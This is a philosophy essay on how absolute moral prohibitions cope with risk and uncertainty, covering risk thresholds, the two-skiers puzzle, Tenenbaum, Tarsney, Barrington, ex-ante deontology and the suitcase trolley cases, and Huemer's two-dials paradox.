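A rule against taking any risk of wrongdoing would forbid almost everything. Whatever you do this afternoon, there is a tiny chance that you once promised not to do it and have forgotten. If you drive, you might kill a pedestrian. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) quotes Kagan's description of someone who follows such a rule and stays huddled in a corner, "not daring to move, trying not to breathe too loudly".

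If an absolute prohibition applies only when you are certain of the facts, it forbids almost nothing, because you are almost never certain. You could shoot the skier when you were 99.99% sure that he was innocent, if saving ten people was a good enough reason.

A risk limit looks more sensible, but it can permit each of two acts and still forbid doing both. Suppose the limit, *t*, is 5%. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits you to shoot each skier, whether or not you shoot the other. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Shooting both therefore carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit, so the rule forbids it.

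Huemer finds this paradoxical because he accepts a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. The principle does not apply when two acts interfere with each other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might make a bomb safe by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but blow herself up by cutting both. It is then right to cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. Shooting one skier does not interfere with shooting the other in this way.

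Criminal courts have the same problem on a larger scale. If a court convicts 100 people and is 99% certain of each one's guilt, the chance that all of them are guilty is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. So there is about a 63% chance that the court has convicted at least one innocent person. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to be about 99.95% certain in every case. To meet the same 5% limit, a country that convicts a million people would need a chance of error of about one in twenty million for each conviction.

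The philosopher Patrick Hawley defended absolutism by applying the limit on risk to a whole sequence of acts, so that a person who has already taken one risk may not be allowed to take another. Huemer replies that this would make the standard of proof depend on who was on the jury. A juror who had never convicted anyone could vote to convict at 95% certainty, while one who had once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99%. If jurors also had to count the risks that other juries had taken, the standard would rise with every trial in the country.

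Anscombe could object that a court which convicts in good faith does not knowingly punish an innocent person, even if its judges know that some of their verdicts must be wrong. Huemer thinks it also seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish innocent people. An absolutist does not have to agree, since she may think that knowing some verdicts are wrong is different from knowing that a particular defendant is innocent. But she still has to say how sure a judge must be that a defendant is guilty before convicting him.

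Consequentialists can face the problem too if they give one good lexical priority over another. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below *t* of producing a masterpiece. Each gift, considered alone, is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. Together, the gifts have more than a *t* chance of producing a masterpiece, so no amount of help for the poor could be better. The problem comes from letting one consideration outweigh any amount of another, whether or not that consideration is a constraint.

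### Double effect and the innocence of the victim

The doctrine of double effect seems to avoid the problem of uncertainty, because it limits the absolute rule to intended harm. A bomber pilot can't be certain that no civilian will die in a raid, but he may be certain that he is not aiming at civilians. If so, he can fly without any risk of breaking the rule. Jackson and Smith doubted that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer notes that an absolutist could meet this objection by forbidding only consciously intended harm.

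Huemer's more serious objection is that if you shoot the skier, you know that you intend to shoot him but not whether he is innocent. The rule therefore still needs a threshold for how likely his innocence must be before shooting him is prohibited.

An absolutist might answer that the rule forbids only acts that are intentional under the description "harming someone innocent". Huemer replies with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot doesn't need his victims to be innocent, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had turned out to be a soldier. The revised rule would therefore excuse him, although terror bombing is a standard example of what double effect forbids. To condemn him, the absolutist has to extend the rule to intentionally harming people whom one has good reason to believe innocent, and then say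 how good that reason must be.

Double effect still helps a careful driver, who does not intend to harm anyone, but not a judge, a soldier or someone with a rifle, who intends to harm a particular person and is unsure what that person has done.

### Counting each person's risk separately

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect individual people. Each skier, if innocent, has a claim not to be killed, but the two have no further claim as a pair. The risk limit should therefore apply to each person separately, not to their combined risk. On this view, you may shoot both skiers if each has a 4% chance of being innocent, and a court may convict 100 defendants if each has a 1% chance of being innocent.

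This fits well with the refusal to aggregate in rescue cases, and it avoids the paradox as long as the risks fall on different people. If two acts each carry a 4% risk of wronging the same person, together they again exceed the limit. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, but he thinks the larger problem is how the rule ranks options. In his example, the limit is 10%, and a soldier, Joe, can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than would be lost.

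| Tactic | Greatest risk of wrongly killing any one person | Average number of innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

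If Joe's only options were to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the rule would require him to destroy the city. A million innocent people would certainly die, but nobody could know in advance who they would be.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, makes a similar objection with a much smaller risk. You want to drive to a shop for running shoes, but driving will release a virus that is certain to kill exactly one of the world's seven billion people. Each person's risk is one in seven billion, which is low enough for us to accept on a shopping trip. Yet surely you may not drive when you know that someone will die as a result. Tenenbaum argues that imposing a risk is wrong because of the wrong that it may lead to. When it does lead to one, a particular victim has a claim of her own, and in this case you know in advance that there will be such a victim.

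The rule could also limit the total number of innocent people an act is likely to kill. That would rule out destroying a city and releasing the virus. But it would do so by adding up risks to different people, and the two skiers would again be a problem.

### Risk and the kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks the mistake is an earlier assumption, that a risk of doing wrong is a fraction of the wrong. He calls this the *multiplicative model*, in which we assign a value to a wrong and multiply it by its probability. The calculation makes sense for an investor, who wants as much money as possible. But a deontologist who thinks lying is disrespectful is not trying to minimize a quantity of disrespect, and she has no obvious reason to think that a 10% risk of lying is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

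Tenenbaum accepts that probability matters. A driver taking food to a famine may cross farmland at harvest time, when children are not allowed to play there, but not during the school holidays. On his view, the higher risk makes crossing during the holidays a different kind of act. As an illustration, he suggests rules that forbid killing, permit endangering someone's life only for a very significant good, and permit trivial risks for small goods. A high-speed chase might be permissible to stop a murderer, but not to make another driver apologize.

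The probability of harm alone doesn't determine which of these categories an act falls into. Tenenbaum says he is such a poor shot that a man might be more likely to die riding in his car than being shot at by him from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering the man. Similarly, a parent may take a child white-water rafting but may not dangle a baby from a high window to give it fresh air, even if nobody knows which is riskier.

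Tenenbaum applies absolute rules according to what people know. Suppose you have invited a guest who may be vegetarian. You have a duty to serve vegetarian food if she is, so you need to find out. Concluding that she probably eats meat because she has always lived in Texas would not be enough. Similarly, a code might permit you to kill someone if you know that he is a culpable attacker, and absolutely forbid it otherwise. If you know that each of two skiers is a murderer, you may shoot both without adding up any probabilities.

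But a version of the puzzle returns with a soldier in a long war. Each time he fires, he knows that his target is legitimate. He also knows that anyone who fires often enough will eventually make a mistake, so before the war he can't know that he will kill only legitimate targets. Whether he may fight then seems to depend on whether he considers the whole war or one shot at a time, which Tenenbaum agrees would be absurd.

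He answers that a series of acts can amount to something different from its parts. Going to war differs from firing a shot, for example, and setting up courts differs from holding a trial. In other cases, dividing up an act makes no moral difference. If you fire a six-chamber gun with four bullets in it at Mary, the chance that it goes off is about 67%. If you instead fire six such guns at her with one bullet in each, the chance that at least one goes off is almost the same, and you wrong her to almost the same degree.

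A series of acts can also be riskier than any one of them. Suppose you take your dog to an office where one colleague, you don't know which, has an allergy that would be dangerous only if that person got stuck in a lift with the dog. The risk is tiny, and you may take it. Then you become the lift operator and ride up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but together the rides are a serious danger. Tenenbaum's view can permit each act in a series and forbid the series. He considers this an advantage, while Huemer finds it paradoxical.

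Appealing to knowledge may not keep results out of the decision, because what someone knows may depend on what is at stake. Tenenbaum imagines that he owns a llama, Larry, and charges children to pet it. He knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he can let a little girl who hates being spat on pet Larry. Then he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agonizing pain for the rest of her life. Larry is no more likely to spit than before, but it now seems wrong to let her near him. Tenenbaum suggests that with so much at stake, he may no longer *know* that Larry won't spit.

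If the size of a possible harm can raise the standard for knowledge, an absolutist must prevent the size of a possible benefit from lowering it. Otherwise, if enough people were below the avalanche, very weak evidence would let you "know" that the skier was a murderer.

### A limit from the ranking of outcomes

If we keep a numerical limit, we face the objection Ellis made about the number of hostages: what could make 5% right and 4% wrong? Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a limit from how an absolutist ranks outcomes, without multiplying wrongs by probabilities.

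The argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give you a one-in-two chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket gives you any chance of $2. Choosing the heads ticket would be hard to justify, however you feel about risk.

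Suppose you have a ticket for a big game this afternoon and vaguely remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house. You can't contact her. Let *p* be the probability that you promised. For someone who thinks promises bind absolutely, keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If you made no promise, the game would be more fun than painting. For each choice, the table shows the probability of a result at least as good as each outcome.

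| Outcome | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | *p* | 0 |
| Seeing the game, having made no promise | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Painting, having made no promise | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |

Painting is at least as good a bet in every row if *p* is at least 1 − *p*, which means at least 50%. So you may not go to the game if you probably made the promise. If there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and spoil the afternoon, the second row requires only that *p* be at least two thirds of 1 − *p*, so the threshold for *p* falls to 40%.

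A limit of 50% is much too high for a judge. Tarsney accepts this and treats the limit as a minimum standard, to which deontologists can add stricter principles for serious wrongs. But those principles would then largely decide the cases that matter, and they would need their own justification.

The argument also assumes that keeping a promise is supremely good, not just that breaking one is supremely bad. This is less natural for a ban on killing, since most of us refrain from killing all day and it would be strange to count that as a supreme achievement. If not shooting an innocent skier is merely neutral, then whenever the skier might be guilty, shooting has some chance of a better outcome than refraining can offer, so refraining doesn't dominate. Tarsney argues that dominance can give a much lower limit, without needing both assumptions, when people are also very unsure about the value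 of everything else at stake.

For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes that deontologists judge each choice separately and never ask whether a combination of choices is over the limit. You may then shoot both. Jackson and Smith had imagined a marksman who could kill both with one bullet, and Tarsney says that this would still be two choices, since the marksman could have killed either skier alone. But if the only options were to kill both or neither, there would be just one choice, and its risk would be 7.84%. So you could shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive, but thinks every absolutist has to accept something at least as awkward, and supports this with a series of steps:

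1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten people.
2. So a thousand people may each do this, with different victims and different groups of ten.
3. So one person may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. So she may do it a thousand times at the same moment, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. So she may press one master button that has the same effect.
6. So she may press it even if the separate buttons do not exist.
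7. So she may press it even if she knows that exactly ten of her thousand targets are innocent.
8. So she may press it even if she knows their names.

By the last step, she is killing ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, so an absolutist has to reject one of the steps. Rejecting the third gives each person a lifetime limit on moral risk, so someone who has reached hers is forbidden to do what her neighbour may do. Rejecting the seventh means permitting her to press the button when it is 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person and might kill hundreds, but forbidding it when it will kill exactly ten. Tarsney would reject the sixth, but admits that whether the separate buttons exist seems irrelevant.

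Threshold deontologists can accept the conclusion, since ten thousand lives may be enough to override the constraint. For an absolutist, the steps are a warning that accepting a small risk can lead to deciding by calculation whether to kill, even if she never makes an exception for a known innocent.

### Building the prohibition into a decision rule

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) argues that critics have read too much into absolutism. The claim that certain acts are always wrong does not determine how to rank acts that might be wrong, so an absolutist can choose among several decision theories. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* argues that absolutists face a problem if they decide whether an act is forbidden solely from its possible outcomes and their probabilities. They need a fixed limit, and will end up permitting some acts one by one while forbidding the same acts described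 as a sequence. An absolutist can instead compare the available acts and give what is right priority over what is good.

One way to do this is to choose the act with the least expected wrongdoing, meaning the seriousness of each possible wrong multiplied by its probability, and to consider benefits only to break ties. This rule never permits each of two acts while forbidding the two together. But unless rescuing the ten people is also a duty of the highest rank, you would have to let them die even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the skier was innocent. Lee-Stronach acknowledges how strict this is.

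A less strict rule puts a ceiling on the value of benefits. Suppose wrongfully killing someone counts as −100, and the total benefit of an act can approach 5 but never reach it. If saving ten people is worth 4.5, you may shoot one skier who has a 4% chance of being innocent, because the expected wrong is 4. Shooting two such skiers has an expected wrong of 8, which no benefit could outweigh. Huemer's principle does not apply, because shooting the second skier is right only if you don't shoot the first.

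The second group of ten then dies because saving the first group already accounts for most of the value that rescues can have. The rule also counts against criminal courts. If a wrongful conviction has a value of −100, a system that convicts 100 people, each with 99% certainty of guilt, has an expected wrong of 100. This outweighs the benefits of punishment, which can be worth at most 5.

Lee-Stronach justifies the ceiling by claiming that doing good has its full moral value only if you do it without wronging anyone. Someone who makes a whole society happy by torturing a child deserves little or no credit for the happiness. This is plausible when the child really suffers, but less so when you merely took a risk and the skier turned out to be guilty, because then nobody has suffered a wrong that could reduce the value of the rescue.

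Barrington proposes five conditions for a good rule:

1. No benefit can justify a large enough risk of breaking a duty.
2. Benefits can justify a small enough risk.
3. More serious violations count for more.
4. More probable violations count for more.
5. Higher duties take precedence over lower ones.

A rule that ignores small probabilities treats a slight risk of crashing a car as no worse if the crash would also launch the world's nuclear weapons. It also makes too much depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose two commanders want to test the same kind of missile, which has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and the rule ignores any possibility below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he may not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2%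 chance of being hit, so the rule ignores both possibilities and she may fire.

A ceiling on benefits fails the fifth condition. In Barrington's example, the president of a charity will save five million lives by going to work, and he can save one more by taking a car that costs him an extra dollar to run. Because the value of five million lives is already close to the ceiling, the additional life is worth less than the dollar under the ceiling.

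Barrington's own rule, Filtered Maximization, works like the captain's two-stage procedure. It first removes every act whose expected violation of duty is too large, then picks the remaining act with the best expected results, counting possible violations among the bad results. Suppose each killing counts as −10 million and the filter removes anything worse than −1,000. A person may then take at most a one-in-10,000 risk of killing someone. Driving a safe car with a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone scores −10 and passes the filter, so its owner can drive to work if the trip is worth more than 10. The car linked to the nuclear weapons has the same one-in-a-million chance of crashing, but a crash would kill eight billion people. That is an average of 8,000 deaths, so the filter removes driving it. When some duties rank above others, the rule filters once for each rank.

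The rule meets all five conditions, but it has odd consequences of its own. Suppose the filter allows up to a 5% risk of killing someone. You are pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded, but you don't know which. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. If an empty one is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. The 1% risk passes the filter, so with enough lives at stake you should pull. Yet if you knew that the next chamber was loaded, you would have to refuse, and if you knew that it was empty, you would have no reason to pull. Barrington thinks there are good arguments on both sides about whether this should trouble an absolutist.

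Suppose 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, so you may not pull the trigger. You could toss five coins and pull only if they all come up heads. The chance of killing Amber would then be 0.99/32, or about 3%, and the plan would pass the filter. Barrington finds it hard to see how an absolutist could justify this, or how any theory that permits small risks could avoid it. You could not carry out the plan by hand, because after five heads the risk would be 99% again and the rule would forbid you to fire, but you could build a machine to toss the coins and fire the gun.

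*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) applies absolute prohibitions to AI design, using a related rule that rounds small expected violations to zero.

### Whether a risk limit rests on expected results

Huemer avoids all these puzzles by giving up absolutism for a form of threshold deontology. He uses the multiplication that Portmore described, weighting the reason against murder by the probability that the act is murder. If the reason against an act that is certainly murder weighs as much as 1,000 lives, shooting a skier with a 4% chance of innocence is justified only if it saves more than 40 people, and shooting two such skiers only if it saves more than 80. The thresholds for separate shootings always add up to the threshold for all of them together, and Huemer can't see what evidence would favour absolutism over this view.

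Deontologists disagree about whether they can make such calculations and still be deontologists. Tarsney thinks they would lose most of what was distinctive about their view. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that decision theory only looks like consequentialist reasoning and should not put them off. Lazar's *In dubious battle* rejects a fixed standard for killing, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Lazar is right that multiplying by a probability does not make someone a consequentialist. If *W* is large because I would be the killer, my calculation has the same form as a consequentialist's, but its verdicts and its ground can both differ.

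A critic can say that an absolutist who keeps a fixed limit must have chosen it by its expected results, even though she seems further from consequentialism. Suppose a court thinks that convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and *p* is the probability that the defendant is innocent. The court does best to convict when *p* × *k* is less than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is less than 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 19, the limit is 5%. Every possible limit matches some value of *k*, so the critic can always describe the absolutist as if she had made this calculation.

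The match holds only while the stakes stay the same. If releasing a particular defendant would probably lead to twenty more murders, a consequentialist will lower *k* for his trial and convict on weaker evidence. An absolutist with a 5% limit will still acquit him if there is a 6% chance he is innocent, however many murders follow. Their verdicts differ for the same reason as in the hostage case.

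It is harder to justify a limit above zero without appealing to results. The usual reason is that a zero limit would forbid everything, but an absolutist could avoid that by telling people to take whichever option carries the least risk of wrongdoing. Such a code would always permit something. The problem is that almost nobody could drive, courts could hardly ever convict anyone, and people's lives would be much worse. So the case for any limit people could live with depends partly on its results.

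The best limit need not be the one with the best expected results. A court may owe every defendant the same standard of proof, even if a lower standard for certain crimes would do more good. A rule may also, like Tenenbaum's, treat firing a gun at someone more strictly than driving past him, even when the risk is equal. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) instead recommends that people who are unsure which moral theory is right use deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable, looking for judgments that fit together.

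An absolutist can also ask whether the people exposed to a risk have reason to accept it. Most people whom a driver might hit do, because they also benefit from cars. The skier with a 4% chance of innocence does not benefit from being shot. But before anyone knew who would be skiing and who would be standing below, he might have preferred a rule that allowed the shot, because he was ten times as likely to be one of the people it would save as to be the skier.

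## When breaking the rule is in everyone's interest

*People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2023) describes an emergency in which you have to decide whether to kill one of three people to save the other two, when no one yet knows which one would die.

Aye, Bea and Cee are each trapped in a suitcase. Two of the suitcases are on a railway track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Somebody has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where, not even the people inside. If you push a lever, the suitcase on the footbridge will fall and stop the trolley, killing the person in that suitcase and saving the other two.

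Each person has a 1/3 chance of being on the bridge and a 2/3 chance of being on the track, so pushing the lever lowers everyone's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. All three would ask you to push it if they cared only about surviving. But you would be using one person's body to save two others, as in Footbridge. If the suitcases were transparent and everyone could see that Aye was on the bridge, most deontologists would tell you not to push the lever.

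*Ex-ante deontology* ("ex ante" means "beforehand") is meant to fit both judgments. It requires you to do whatever gives everyone the best prospects, given what people know at the time, even if you harm some of them to help others. In all other cases, it forbids harming some people to help others. So you should push the lever when the suitcases are opaque, but not when they are transparent.

This exception has its own justification, similar to Donagan's reason for letting the trapped explorers use their dynamite. Nozick objected that a person used to benefit others gets nothing that outweighs his sacrifice. With opaque suitcases, though, each person gets a better chance of living in return for the risk of being the one who falls.

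Two other philosophers hold intermediate views. Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) argues that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody. Kowalczyk reports that Hare thinks that once you know who is where, your reasons for and against pushing can't be ranked, so you may do either. Setiya's *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020) also argues that ignorance of who will die affects the ethics of killing. But Setiya thinks you may leave the lever alone even when you don't know who will die, because people have a right to be free of unwanted intervention.

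| View | Opaque suitcases | Transparent suitcases |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Push | Push |
| Hare | Push | Either |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Setiya | Either | Don't push |
| Orthodox deontology | Don't push | Don't push |

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, asks how much you would have to learn before pushing the suitcase on the bridge became wrong. In an example of Hare's, you see an ear sticking out of the suitcase. It seems odd that seeing an ear, or half a face, could make pushing wrong when it had been a duty.

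Ex-ante deontologists can give a fairly precise answer. If Aye has a chance *p* of being on the bridge, pushing kills him with probability *p* and not pushing kills him with probability 1 − *p*. Pushing is in his interest if *p* is below one half, so the ear matters only if it makes him more likely than not to be on the bridge. Ex-ante deontologists also have to say whose knowledge counts, because if six identical twins are in danger and you can't tell which of them is on the bridge, the twin on the bridge still knows he is there.

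### When the decision takes more than one step

Kowalczyk's main objection to ex-ante deontology is that it goes wrong when people learn something between one decision and the next. Suppose the lever is so rusty that you have to start pushing it at 12:00 and keep pushing until the trolley arrives at 13:15. At 13:00, everyone will look out of their suitcases. If you stop then, the person on the bridge will realize what nearly happened and be mildly traumatized.

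At 12:00, pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 13:00, you see that Aye is on the bridge. Pushing is no longer in his interest, so you stop. Bea and Cee die, and Aye is traumatized. If you had walked away at noon, Bea and Cee would still have died, but Aye would not have been traumatized.

You could avoid this by predicting at noon that you will stop, and not starting. But suppose the lever is well oiled, and you can push it either at 12:00 or at 13:00. If you push it at 12:00, the two survivors will be mildly traumatized by an hour of screaming from the person who fell. Waiting would be better for everyone if you were still going to push at 13:00, but you know that you won't, because by then you will see whom you are killing. So you push at noon, and the two survivors suffer only so that you can act before you know who will die.

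The same reasoning can lead you to destroy knowledge you already have. Suppose you know who is in which suitcase, the three people inside don't, and you have a pill that would make you forget. They will beg you to take it, because you will push the lever only if you forget. Some ignorance is useful in ethics, as when a teacher avoids bias by marking exams without seeing the names, but here you would be using ignorance to avoid acting on your own moral principles.

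On a third version of the view, you should carry out any plan that was in everyone's interest when you could have adopted it. With the well-oiled lever, you would wait until 13:00 and then push, even though you could see Aye. Thomson once held a similar view. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she allowed an exception to the ban on killing if it had earlier been to everyone's advantage in a group that one of them would later be killed, and the only thing that had changed was that people had found out who it would be.

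On this version, what you may do now can depend on what you foresaw long ago. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that you would face a case with transparent suitcases in 2020. Whether you may push the lever in 2020 would depend on whether you had also foreseen who would be in which suitcase. Kowalczyk finds this hard to believe and asks how far back we would have to look.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the view recommends consequentialism if we apply it at an early enough point. If you committed yourself today to doing what a consequentialist would do in every choice between killing and letting die, you would improve everyone's prospects. For example, if five of six people will one day need organs that only the sixth can supply, and no one yet knows who will fall ill, a policy of operating lowers each person's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6. A surgeon who had adopted this policy in time would have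 to kill the young man in Transplant for his organs.

But a policy like this has to benefit everyone, and real people do not face equal risks. Someone with excellent health and a common blood type might be more likely to supply organs than to need them. A commenter on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* raised a similar doubt. He imagined a mad scientist assigning seven friends at random to the roles in a trolley case, and thought the friends should agree beforehand that whoever gets the lever will pull it. In real cases, he added, the victims may have been more likely than the others to become victims, and so would not have agreed. A defender of early commitment could suppose that people commit before they know their own state of health, but would then need a reason to choose that time.

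### From a coin toss to giving up the constraint

Kowalczyk also gives a general argument against compromises of this kind. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two situations you face. If it lands heads, you can harm Bea by 1 unit to benefit Aye by 2. If it lands tails, you can harm Aye by 1 to benefit Bea by 2. You will see how the coin lands before you act.

1. You may not plan to intervene only on heads or only on tails, because what you may do to people can't depend on which of them it is.
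2. Intervening either way gives each person an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1. That is in both their interests, so you may not plan never to intervene.
3. You must therefore plan to intervene however the coin lands. If that is the right plan, you must carry it out once the coin has landed.
4. Whether you may harm one person to help another doesn't depend on whether anyone was once ignorant of who would lose.
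5. So you must harm Bea by 1 to benefit Aye by 2 even if everyone knew from the start that she would be the loser.

If all this is right, an exception meant only for cases where everyone's interests agree ends up covering cases where they conflict. If we replace the coin with a many-sided die, the argument implies that you should always treat people as each of them would choose to be treated if they were equally likely to be any one of them. This is close to Harsanyi's test. The philosopher Brian Barry objected to such tests. He said he might accept that he would choose a principle if he didn't know his own position, and still ask, "So what?" Kowalczyk answers that in cases like the suitcases, people actually don't know their positions.

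The result is not quite utilitarianism. If it is rational to be cautious about risk, a gain of 2 might not make up for a possible loss of 1. Someone who gives up constraints can also still believe she may sometimes put her own projects ahead of the greater good. But she can no longer object that the surgeon in Transplant is using one person to save five.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. If two people toss a coin for the last life jacket, the loser can't complain when the winner puts it on, though he could if somebody had known in advance how the coin would land. So past ignorance seems to matter in this case. Kowalczyk could reply that the loser is bound by his agreement to the toss, while Aye, Bea and Cee have agreed to nothing.

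### Helping people one at a time

An orthodox deontologist can reject the second step and leave the lever alone even when the suitcases are opaque. Hare argues against this position. He claims that it is fine to act in a single person's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals may together make up a dealing with a group.

Kowalczyk adapts one of Hare's cases to show this. A second track runs beside the first, with its own runaway trolley and footbridge, and three suitcases full of sand. You can swap suitcases containing people with the ones in the same positions on the second track, still without learning who is where. If you move anyone, the suitcase on the second bridge will fall and stop the second trolley, whether it contains sand or a person.

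| Whom you move | Aye's risk of death | Bea's risk | Cee's risk | Chance that one person's body saves another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Aye | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Aye and Bea | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Moving Aye is like performing a dangerous operation on a patient who will probably die without it. The move might kill him, but it halves his risk of dying and affects nobody else. Moving Bea and then Cee does the same for each of them, so it seems you should move all three. Doing so has the same effect as pushing the original lever, and Kowalczyk thinks it would be absurd to help everyone one at a time but refuse to help them all at once.

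A deontologist could stop after moving Aye, because moving Bea too creates a 2/3 chance that one of them will die as a shield for the other. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism". Aye and Bea are the only people at risk, and both would gladly accept the arrangement, so the deontologist would be protecting them from something neither of them minds.

She could also accept each step and still reject the whole, as Tenenbaum did with the dog in the lift. Kowalczyk gives an example of what this might cost. A timer now decides who moves, and you can stop it at any of four times:

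- At 12:00, nobody moves, and the shock of stopping so early mildly traumatizes whoever survives.
- At 12:30, all three move.
- At 13:00, Aye and Bea move.
- At 13:30, Aye moves.

If you never stop the timer, nobody moves. At 13:30, you would stop it for Aye's sake. Knowing this, you would stop it at 13:00 to help Bea as well, and at 12:30 to help Cee too. If you think it is wrong to move all three, you have to stop the timer at noon to prevent yourself from moving them. The survivor is then traumatized, and nobody is better off than if you had done nothing. To avoid this, you would at some point have to refuse to help the only person affected.

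The conflict can arise even when everyone knows all the facts. In another of Kowalczyk's cases, you choose who is on the bridge and whether that person falls.

| Button | On the bridge | Falls? | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aye | No | Bea and Cee |
| 2 | Bea | Yes | Bea |
| 3 | Bea | No | Aye and Cee |
| 4 | Cee | Yes | Cee |
| 5 | Cee | No | Aye and Bea |
| 6 | Aye | Yes | Aye |

Button 2 is better for Cee than button 1 and worse for nobody, since Bea dies either way. But pressing button 2 kills Bea as a means, so a deontologist will prefer button 3. Button 4 is better again, because it saves Aye and makes nobody worse off than button 3 does. The pattern continues to button 6, which she must reject in favour of button 1, so for every button there is another she should have pressed instead.

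She can break the circle by refusing to move from button 1 to button 2. Many deontologists would also forbid a surgeon to kill a patient for his heart an hour before he would have died anyway. On this view, Bea has a complaint about being killed as a means even though she loses nothing by it. Kowalczyk thinks this ignores Cee, the only one who has anything to lose.

### Huemer's two dials

Huemer's *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) presents a related problem in which two acts each seem wrong but together benefit everyone. Huemer defines weak deontology as the view that there is some way of harming a person that a greater but comparable benefit to others can't justify. Absolutists and threshold deontologists both accept this view.

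Mary works in a prison where two innocent prisoners, A and B, are strapped to machines that give them electric shocks. She can't turn the machines off, but she can adjust two dials. The first increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. The second increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much.

| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
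| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

It seems wrong for Mary to turn the first dial, because that tortures A more severely to help B. Turning the second seems wrong for the same reason, even after she has turned the first. Huemer adds the principle that two wrongs don't make a right: if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both. Mary must therefore leave the dials alone, and both prisoners suffer more than they need to.

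*The Biggest Problem with Deontology* describes a version with money, in which one computer program steals $1 from A and gives $2 to B, and another steals $1 from B and gives $2 to A. Running both leaves each person $1 richer, and it is hard to see how anyone could object.

A deontologist could insist that two wrong acts don't become permissible when Mary combines them. But if a single dial reduced both prisoners' pain from 3 to 2, Mary should obviously turn it. Huemer argues that what she may do can't depend on whether we count it as one act or two.

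The more attractive reply is to allow turning both dials because doing so benefits everyone. Huemer calls this ad hoc and tests it with a longer delay. Suppose Mary turns only the first dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, in another prison, she finds the same two prisoners in the same situation and turns only the second dial. Most deontologists would say she acts wrongly both times. Huemer concludes that they should say the same if she waits only one second between the two turns.

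Whether Mary planned both turns may matter more than the delay between them. If she intends from the start to turn both dials, she can justify her plan to each prisoner, though she could not justify either turn alone to both of them. In the ten-year version, she has no such plan. But Huemer supposes that Mary would turn each dial even if she were not going to turn the other. If her action is justified only by her plan, she would then seem to act wrongly, even though both prisoners are better off.

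Huemer also imagines that Mary has lost her memory and finds A's pain at 4 and B's at 1. He thinks it implausible that she would have to find out whether she or another guard had turned the first dial before she was allowed to turn the second. The suitcase case has a similar problem with plans, since what you may do in 2020 depends on what you foresaw in 1990.

In the 2009 paper, Huemer calls consequentialism the only natural way out of his puzzle, though he admits that it has strongly counterintuitive results of its own. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* describes him as a deontologist who has no good solution to the puzzle.

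### Certain victims and actual consent

Another reader, commenting on the suitcase case, argues that the orthodox deontologist can reply that pushing the lever is not better for everyone, because it is worse for the person on the bridge. You don't know that person's name, but you know that somebody is in the suitcase and that you will kill them. This reply resembles Tenenbaum's objection to the shopping trip that releases a virus.

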